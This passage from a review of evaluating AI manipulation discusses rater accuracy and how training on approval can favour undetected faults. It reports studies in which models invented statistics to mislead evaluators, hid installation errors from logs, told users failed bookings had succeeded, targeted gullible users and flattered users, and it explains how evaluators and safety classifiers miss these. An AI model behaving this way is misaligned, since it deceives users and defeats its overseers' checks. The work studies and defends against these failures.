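Participants in the Gemini experiments had a similarly mild view of a one-sided chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the policy conversations gave the version with manipulative instructions an average of 4.24 for helpfulness, against 4.25 for the other version. The averages for offering "a balanced and objective perspective" were 3.50 and 3.70, so people apparently noticed some difference in balance. But both versions had instructions to argue for one side, and both still scored above the middle of the scale. Participants who discussed supplements were more critical and gave both versions less than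 3 for balance, so people don't always accept one-sided advice as fair.

Experiments with invented funds and supplements may underestimate both how careful people are with their own money and health and how much they trust a chatbot they have used for months. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, looking for those that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion.

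Disempowerment in this sense is broader than manipulation. A user who asks a chatbot to decide whether they should leave their partner may hand over an important decision without being tricked. The result still matters for evaluators because a thumbs-up shows that the user was pleased, and people can be pleased by a reply that leaves them less able to judge for themselves. Training a model to win approval could reinforce such replies.

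Experience of persuading other people may not offer much protection either. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Users may therefore face a stronger persuader than any they have learned to resist. These results don't show that anyone failed to recognise manipulation, since good arguments ought to persuade people.

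In earlier experiments summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of facts in a model's answers contributed more to persuasion than personalisation or a larger model did. This kind of influence is hard to question because the person being persuaded would have to check many claims and work out which relevant facts were missing, while still following the conversation.

### What lie detection can and can't tell us

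Psychologists have studied lie detection for much longer than AI manipulation. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

That is a sensitivity of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%. If 0.5% of a model's outputs were manipulative and raters performed at the same rates, only 0.6% of the outputs they flagged would be manipulative, compared with 0.5% of outputs chosen at random.

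But detecting lies is only loosely comparable to detecting AI manipulation. In a lie detection experiment, the researchers know whether the speaker lied, while people can disagree about whether an output is manipulative even after seeing all the evidence. Many manipulative outputs also contain no lies, so someone who could detect every false statement still would not flag the bank chatbot's three true sentences about its fund.

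The experiments also mostly involved people judging other people, whose behaviour can reveal a lie. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers seemed more deceptive when they were strongly motivated to be believed. A chatbot shows no physical signs of nervousness, such as sweating or avoiding eye contact, and it can produce a false reassurance as fluently as a true one.

In other ways, raters of AI outputs have an advantage. They can reread a transcript, look up its claims and compare the chatbot's earlier statements with its later ones. People in a typical lie detection experiment hear a stranger's short statement and have to go by their impression. The 54% figure is therefore a reason for caution about unaided judgement, but it doesn't predict the performance of trained raters.

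Bond and DePaulo report that people tend to regard whoever they are talking to as honest, and this finding seems more likely to carry over to the targets of AI manipulation. It would help explain why most people who talked to the manipulative agents found them helpful. Assuming honesty is sensible in ordinary life, where most statements are true, but it makes people poor at recognising the rare conversation in which the other side has a hidden goal.

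### Klenk's doubts about human judgement

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that users have a questionable record of spotting manipulation. Klenk raises this as an objection to training a model on people's ratings of how manipulative outputs are, since that method depends on their ability to spot manipulation. A developer might use such ratings in the hope of avoiding the philosophical disputes.

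Klenk also points out that ordinary judgements about manipulation sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. This doesn't necessarily mean that the ordinary judgements are wrong. If raters think an open guilt trip is manipulative and a philosopher who requires hidden influence does not, the philosopher's definition may be too narrow. But the developer still has to choose whose judgement to train on, and collecting more labels won't settle that.

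A harder problem is that the words of a message may not show whether it is manipulative. Klenk gives the example "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a reasonable complaint. He thinks telling them apart probably requires knowing why the speaker chose those words. The problem is especially severe on his own account, which defines manipulation as indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons, because a rater can't see that indifference in the text. On Noggle's account, a rater can at least check whether the promise was made and whether the guilt is deserved.

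Klenk's last concern is that an AI might change its users' standards for what counts as manipulation, so that they come to regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion. For example, a companion chatbot might say that it feels abandoned whenever its user logs off. After a year of this, the user may describe it as affectionate and sincerely answer "no" when asked in a survey whether it is manipulative. Klenk concludes that designers shouldn't simply revise their theory of manipulation to match what such users think.

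These are mainly philosophical arguments, and Klenk describes empirical research on how people identify manipulation as in its infancy. The newer evidence partly supports him. Experts and laypeople disagreed about borderline cues, and most targets were content with manipulative agents. But Shen's annotators could tell a steering model from a neutral one, so raters' judgement has some value, though how much seems to depend heavily on how openly the model steers.

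### Would more raters solve the problem?

A defender of human evaluation can reply that individual raters only need to beat chance, provided that the developer combines enough of them. The arithmetic supports this if raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose 1,000 such people judge each output, each with the 47% sensitivity and 39% false alarm rate from lie detection. About 470 would flag a faulty output and 390 a sound one, so a simple majority vote would miss most faults. But if the developer acted whenever more than 430 people flagged an output, the panel would catch over 99% of faults, with a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. If 0.5% of outputs were faulty, about half of the panel's flags would be right, compared with 0.6% of a single rater's.

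The calculation depends on independence. If every pair of raters has errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of n judgements is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, a panel of 1,000 is worth about ten independent raters, and no panel can be worth more than ten however large it grows. Ten raters as weak as these would be little use.

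Shared blind spots are even worse, because a larger panel can be more certain to miss the same manipulation. Suppose half of a chatbot's manipulative outputs are guilt trips, which 90% of raters flag, and the other half steer people with selected facts, which only 15% flag. Raters also flag 20% of sound outputs, perhaps because they dislike the tone. The average rater catches 52.5% of the manipulative outputs, which is well above chance.

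A majority vote of 101 such raters would flag almost every guilt trip, miss almost every output that steers people with selected facts and raise almost no false alarms. Its sensitivity would be about 50%, slightly lower than a single rater's. Requiring fewer flags wouldn't help, because raters flag the selective outputs less often than the sound ones. The panel's excellent precision and strong agreement could easily lead the developer to conclude that the chatbot had only a small problem with guilt trips.

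It is unclear how far real raters share the same blind spots. People differ in what sways them, and Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful financial option. A mixed panel should therefore catch some outputs that a uniform one would miss. But many people like friendly, confident advice and assume that a helpful speaker is honest, and recruiting more raters from the same public won't remove these tendencies.

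Raters who read a single conversation can't detect manipulation that leaves its text unchanged. Suppose a bank's chatbot would recommend an expensive fund in the same words whether it had compared every fund honestly or had been instructed to sell that one. Raters would be equally likely to flag the recommendation in both cases, so even a million flags would contain no information about the hidden instructions. But someone who saw a thousand of the bank's conversations might notice that nearly all of them ended with the same fund.

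## What happens when a model is trained on evaluators' approval?

If an evaluator approves a manipulative output, that output may harm the user who receives it. If the developer also trains the model on that approval, the model becomes more likely to write similar outputs for everyone.

### How approval can select for faults

Evaluators approve some faulty outputs, and training on their approval makes the kinds of output they approve more common. If they approve some kind of faulty output more often than sound outputs, its share will grow. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model has no goal of deceiving anyone.

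Suppose 10% of a chatbot's outputs are manipulative. Raters approve 80% of the manipulative outputs, perhaps because those outputs are charming, but only 50% of the rest. Out of 1,000 outputs, they approve 80 manipulative ones and 450 others, so 15% of the approved outputs are manipulative. The table shows what happens if each new version of the chatbot reproduces the mix that raters approved in the previous round.

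| Rounds of training | Manipulative share of outputs | Share of outputs that raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 15% | 55% |
| 2 | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 31% | 59% |
| 4 | 42% | 63% |
| 5 | 54% | 66% |

A developer who looked only at approval would see steady improvement.

With miss rate m and false alarm rate f, each round multiplies the odds that an output is manipulative by

m / (1 − f)

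Here the ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The manipulative share grows only if this ratio is greater than 1, meaning evaluators pass faulty outputs more often than sound ones. Missing some faults isn't enough to make it grow. For example, an evaluator with 70% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate passes 30% of the faulty outputs and 95% of the sound ones, so training on that evaluator's approval would make manipulation rarer.

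But evaluators who do well on average can still pass one kind of manipulation more often than they pass sound outputs. The earlier raters, for example, flag 90% of guilt trips, 15% of outputs that steer people with selected facts, and 20% of sound outputs. Suppose each of these two kinds of manipulation makes up 5% of the chatbot's outputs at the start.

| Rounds of training | Guilt trips | Selected facts | All manipulation | Raters' sensitivity |
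|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 23% |
| 5 | Almost none | 7.0% | 7.0% | 15% |
| 20 | Almost none | 15.7% | 15.7% | 15% |

The first round of training removes most of the guilt trips, and the developer could reasonably call it a success. Later rounds slowly increase the kind of manipulation that raters can't see. The raters are as careful as before, but their sensitivity has fallen because training has removed the outputs they were good at catching.

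Real training doesn't copy the approved mix exactly. It can also produce faults that were very rare at the start, whereas in these examples a fault that starts at 0% stays there. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the shift happens in practice.

### Evaluators who became easier to fool

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared how accurately paid evaluators judged a model's output before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

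The models each had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The question-answering evaluators were 35 native English speakers from a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement about an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one, while a correct and fully confident judgement about a program paid $9.

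The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

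| Setup | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted: before / after | Judgements that were wrong: before / after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% / 65.1% | 42.9% / 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% / 70.2% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% / 47.9% | 31.3% / 45.7% | 14.3 points |

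Correctness barely rose in any of the three setups. Wen and colleagues call the first measure the false positive rate because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict. For an evaluator looking for faults, it is the miss rate. They calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be explained by the model failing different questions after training.

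In the first setup, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in that setup, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. Evaluators also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

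Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. Some started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more convincing. In an argument about academic publishing, it made up statistics, and one evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. These tests were simple, and training had rewarded passing simple tests, so wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

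These faults were wrong answers and broken programs, so the study doesn't directly measure manipulation in conversation. It does suggest that training can make disconnected outputs harder to detect, and most definitions of deception would include the invented statistics.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but during training the code cut them to about 480 before the model read them. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check whether it was correct.

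The model therefore had little chance of earning more reward by being correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions and improved only its arguments.

They then repeated the general-preference setup with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, as it had when they reproduced the original training. Part of the original result may therefore have depended on the older model or on how it answered.

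This challenge is a strong reason not to treat the 65% and 70% figures as typical of RLHF. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information because human evaluators often can't check everything either. That is a fair point about evaluators, but the original paper didn't mention the missing passages, and few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it had no way to answer.

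The challenge is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. Their improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept those wrong answers. If that rate rose as much as in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%, accepted wrong answers would still fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, because the model would be wrong less often. Users would be slightly better off overall, but those who got a wrong answer would be less likely to notice.

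In the programming setup, cutting affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues think this could explain some of the effect but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. The programming result is therefore the least weakened of the three, though it involved only ten evaluators.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators of real systems also miss information, for instance when an AI agent carries out a long task and shows them only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically which behavior is rewarded when a model is trained on such evaluators' preferences. In its main example, an assistant installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log.

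Here is a version with invented numbers. The installation works 60% of the time. Success is worth 5 points, a visible failure −5, and not trying 0. A hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The evaluator therefore values such a log at −0.6 points.

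| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries and hides any errors | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on the evaluator's preferences would favour hiding errors unless the evaluator was more than 83% sure that the absence of a visible error meant a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever training finds behaviour that looks better to the evaluator than the best available behaviour but is really worse, the evaluator must be overestimating its outcomes more on average than those of the best behaviour, underestimating them less, or both. This follows because the average apparent value of a way of behaving equals its average real value plus the evaluator's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The gap between apparent and real value must therefore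 be larger for the behaviour that training found.

They call the first possibility deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example. The second is overjustification, in which the system gives up something of real value to look as good as it is. They compare it to a student who explains last week's work in such detail that the weekly meeting ends with no time to plan the next week's. A chatbot might similarly pad every answer with reassurance that it has checked its facts, because raters are suspicious of short answers.

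The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator and that there are unlimited comparisons to learn from. It shows that training can go wrong even when evaluators are careful and unbiased, but not how large the effect will be in a real system. For example, a rater who reads the bank chatbot's true statements about its expensive fund can judge everything they see sensibly and still reward the omission.

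### Do evaluators prefer agreement?

Evaluators sometimes like a fault that is plainly visible. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public set of ratings by Anthropic's crowd workers. They had a language model describe how the two replies in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and then measured how well each feature predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful replies.

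The researchers then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user's mistake above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers picked the persuasive replies from 4,096 drafts, while the corrections gave no explanation. The reward model usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time.

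Crowd workers without internet access similarly tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were not the people in the scenario who held the mistaken belief, so flattery alone can't explain their choices. Some of them probably found the wrong argument convincing.

More recent research suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and more varied than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared the Anthropic ratings with two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, people entered their own prompts and voted between replies from different models. Community Alignment records choices by people in five countries and was designed to capture a variety of values. The paper distinguished agreement with valid claims, which is usually helpful, from agreement with invalid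 ones.

The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| Ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was thus a preference for agreeing with people who were right. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured replies that endorsed invalid moral claims, such as a user's bad excuse for reading their partner's messages, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the reply that agreed less. Training on Chatbot Arena's votes would therefore reward sycophancy about such claims, while training on Community Alignment's ratings would mildly discourage it. Bhattacharjee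 and colleagues didn't train models on these ratings, so how much the difference would affect a finished chatbot is unclear. They also warn that if most users' claims are valid, a model might learn to agree in general.

### Models that target susceptible users

Another problem arises when users rate their own conversations, because the model can learn from their messages which kinds of people will approve of which replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. They repeatedly collected ratings and trained the model to imitate the replies users liked and avoid those they disliked.

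| Setting | What the trained model learned |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | To encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs |
| Booking tickets | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about risky actions | To leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | To agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme |

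The main model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on approval. So a fault that is very rare before this training can become common.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% did. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the researchers report that the result didn't depend on this particular clue.

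Such targeting is hard to detect with an ordinary sample. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 users will include only two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of including none. This model also scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

Paid raters are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about them. It can learn only what works on raters in general, unless they hold the conversations themselves and reveal something about their character. Tests with paid raters could therefore be misleading about how the chatbot treats users it knows well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a matching profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for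 GPT-4o Mini. They used invented users and didn't study training on ratings, but their result shows that models already adjust to who they think they are talking to.

The main weakness of the experiments by Williams and colleagues is that the users were simulated. The researchers decided which users would reward bad advice, and they acknowledge that the setting about risky actions was unrealistic. The experiments show what training on such ratings can do to a model, but they don't measure how many real people would give them.

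### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in a real product when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI said the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, published within days of the launch.

According to the second account, from 2 May, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the language app's parrot reply, changing how much each reward counts can be enough to make training favour the worse answer.

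OpenAI then had three kinds of evidence about the new model.

| Evidence | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| User trial | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns from a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and safety, but nothing specifically on sycophancy | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testers | Their impressions from long conversations with the model | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |

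OpenAI overruled the expert testers. None of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

But the user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win thumbs-ups by flattering users would likely do well in it. The expert testers judged the model by OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, so they were more likely to notice responses that users enjoyed but shouldn't have been getting.

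OpenAI's accounts don't establish how much each change contributed. The company published no experiment that removed only the new reward, and it says only that user ratings likely amplified the shift. But Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence that training on paid raters' approval misleads people, accept that training on user feedback has had this effect in real products.

### Can better labels prevent the shift?

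Better labels reduce the share of faulty outputs if they make evaluators less likely to approve faulty outputs than sound ones. In the first example, raters approved 80% of manipulative outputs and 50% of the rest. If a second check removed half of the approved manipulative outputs and no sound ones, approval of manipulative outputs would fall to 40%, below the 50% for the rest, and the manipulative share would shrink with each round. It would shrink as long as the check caught more than 37.5% of the approved manipulative outputs.

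Experiments support this where someone knows the right answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of apparent correctness, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used different reward models to choose the best. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal reward model that always preferred truthful replies still chose a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful reply.

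Manipulation has no answer key of this kind, so developers have to use an imperfect check. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to nudging users away from booking, which the checker was worse at spotting. Similarly, in the second example, a check that catches only guilt trips or only selected facts allows the other to increase.

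Adding safety data was less effective. The harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly declined even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. But the model scored better on standard tests, so a developer could have thought the problem was under control.

Another approach is to correct for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where they knew exactly what the evaluator believed. The corrected training found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attribute one success to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices weren't enough to determine which behaviour was best, and the assistant still hid errors as a result. With real raters, a developer would also have to estimate their beliefs, which differ from person to person.

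### Does less training help?

In the first example, stopping after one round leaves 15% of outputs manipulative, compared with 54% after five. The penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour has a similar effect. In the idealised mathematics of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of one output over another by

e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If manipulative outputs have a reward 0.47 points higher, a β of 1 multiplies their odds by 1.6, the same as one round in the example. Cutting β to 0.2 multiplies them by about 10.5, the same as five rounds.

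Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a gradual shift of this kind using an LLM judge instead of human raters. They trained versions of a small model with paired grading instructions, one emphasising a value such as supportiveness and the other its opposite. After 10 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was on average 0.34 percentage points higher in the versions trained to favour the value than in their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. They chose these values because they were likely to encourage agreement, so other instructions may have less effect.

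However, optimizing more strongly for approval doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model choose from larger numbers of drafts, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that users liked and to repeat their mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so doing less reinforcement learning wouldn't have eliminated it.

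Stopping early also gives up some of the benefits of training, but it loses little if training on evaluators' approval quickly removes the faults they can see. In the second example, the first round cuts guilt trips from 5% to 0.7%, leaving little for later rounds to remove. A developer would like to stop about there, but can't tell when to do so from evaluators' approval, because it keeps rising as the selected facts accumulate.

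### Keeping some evaluators out of training

To see when approval no longer reflects quality, a developer needs evaluators whose judgements don't affect training. These evaluators can flag the problem, but their flags don't change the model unless the developer acts on them, as OpenAI's expert testers discovered.

It also isn't enough for these evaluators to be different people. Those who judged the outputs in the study by Wen and colleagues had taken no part in training the models, but the trained models still fooled them because the evaluators had similar weaknesses to the stand-ins that supplied the reward. The people who originally settled the correct answers to the reading questions had no time limit. A small group working without one would be a much better check than another 35 people with three minutes each.

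Evaluators kept out of training can also become part of it indirectly. Suppose they have an 80% chance of rejecting a manipulative model, and the developer makes a few changes after each rejection and resubmits it. If every version is still manipulative and each verdict is independent, there is an 89% chance that one of the first ten versions will pass and be released.

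## Can an automated ethics module do the evaluator's job?

An ethics module can check every output a chatbot produces, which no team of raters can do. Whether it detects the faults depends partly on how it turns a message into a verdict. This section compares four designs using the language app's reply to the customer who wants to cancel: "Almost nobody who stops now ever starts again, and your tutor will be so disappointed." The company has no figures to support the first claim, and the tutor is a cartoon character that cannot be disappointed.

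### Four ways to reach a verdict

The oldest of the four designs applies explicit rules. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. The governor sits between the software that plans an attack and the weapon. It checks the robot's information about the target against prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war. The robot can fire only if no prohibition applies and an obligation requires the attack.

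A governor for a chatbot might forbid any statistic that isn't in the company's records. It would block the parrot reply if another program could recognize "almost nobody" as a statistical claim. A rule against causing undeserved guilt is just as easy to write, but the governor can't apply it until something else has established that a sentence causes it. Explicit rules do make a verdict easy to check, because anyone can look up which rule the governor applied.

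In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core" that tests the whole system instead of screening its outputs. At unpredictable times, the core copies the running system and places the copy in a simulated world, without either version being able to detect this. It then gives the copy an ethical problem to which the core already has the correct answer. If the copy fails, the core shuts down both versions.

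For the language app, the core might simulate a customer who asks how to cancel. The real customer could still receive the parrot reply, since the core doesn't read live messages, but a failed test would protect later customers. Arnold and Scheutz rely on the fact that it can be much easier to generate a problem together with its solution than to solve it. That helps when the answer is easy to check, such as whether the reply includes the steps for cancelling, but less with free text, where the core would still need some way to recognise a guilt trip. They acknowledge that passing the test doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour.

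The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in 2021. Its developers trained a language model on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations instead of giving it a list of rules. Delphi responds to a short description of an action with a phrase such as "it's rude", so somebody has to describe the parrot reply first, and the wording can affect the judgement. "Telling a customer that a cartoon will miss her" sounds silly but harmless, while "making a customer feel guilty so that she keeps paying" already implies that the reply is wrong. Delphi is now a historical system, but any module that judges a summary instead of the original message has the same weakness.

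Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is a language model trained to classify conversations. It reads a conversation along with a list of hazards, and outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" with the hazard's code. The list for Llama Guard 4, from 2025, includes violent crime, hate, self-harm and defamation, but not manipulation, so the model would almost certainly label the parrot reply safe. Some newer classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read whatever policy the developer supplies, so the language app could add a category for guilt trips without retraining the classifier.

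The fourth design is an LLM judge that applies written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two replies and chooses between them according to a principle, such as preferring the less manipulative one. Its choices then help to train a reward model, as human raters' choices would. The judge would probably choose plain instructions for cancelling over the parrot reply. But if the alternative to the parrot reply were "I've loved seeing you grow", the judge would have to choose the milder manipulation, and training would reward it.

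A developer can instead ask the LLM judge whether a single reply breaks a principle. A good judge could flag the invented statistic and the undeserved guilt. The LLM judge is therefore the most promising of the four designs for detecting manipulation, although its verdict depends on what the underlying model has learned to classify as manipulative.

### Accuracy for offensive and disconnected outputs

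Recent tests seldom measure offence separately from other kinds of harm. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset. On average, the models chose the answer marked as better in 71% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same models averaged 92% on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general test that includes factual accuracy and staying on the subject. This doesn't prove that modules detect disconnected outputs more easily than offensive ones, because some of the models' apparent errors on the safety pairs may be reasonable disagreements about which answer is safer.

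Modules do worse at judging how two statements are related. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 examples, each model matched the majority of 100 human annotators 64% to 72% of the time. Kohli chose many examples that had divided the annotators, so the models would probably do better on blatant contradictions, such as a museum being both open and closed on Mondays.

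The results for emotionally sensitive conversations are even worse. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tested AI counsellors, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge whether the counsellors' replies were harmful. The two judges agreed with each other only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the counsellor. One judge must be wrong whenever they disagree, so at 41% agreement their average error rate was at least 29%. Both are small models, and larger ones may do better.

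### SHIELD and unhealthy companionship

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a module built for conversations with companion chatbots. SHIELD is an ordinary language model instructed to look for five problems: emotional over-attachment, boundary violations, unethical role-play, manipulative engagement and encouragement to withdraw from other people. When it finds one, it adds a warning to the chatbot's reply.

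The researchers put 100 test prompts to five chatbots. One researcher, who had clinical experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the 498 resulting conversations inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64, and 22 of the 433 appropriate conversations for which it gave a result. Its performance depended on which language model ran it.

| Model running SHIELD | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
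|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard 4 flagged nothing, even though it had SHIELD's instructions. Ben-Zion and colleagues don't explain this, but a model trained to detect a fixed set of hazards may be bad at detecting anything else. Sensitivity also depended on how the instructions were worded. It was 59.4% when they fully defined each problem, but fell to 29.7% when they only named the problems, and false alarms fell to about 2.5%.

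About 63% of SHIELD's flags were correct in a test where 13% of the conversations were inappropriate. If only 0.5% had been inappropriate, about 5.5% of its flags would have been correct at the same error rates. The test included only 64 inappropriate conversations, so the 95% confidence interval for SHIELD's sensitivity is wide, from 47% to 71%. Every conversation was a single exchange, so the test couldn't include a chatbot that spends a month discouraging someone from phoning their friends.

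### CogManip and the model's reasoning

A module can sometimes read the reasoning that a model writes before it replies, which raters and users usually can't see. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as advising someone near retirement who is choosing between safe deposits and riskier investments. Each model had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. It talked for four turns with a user played by GPT-4o, and before each reply it wrote a plan for reaching its goal.

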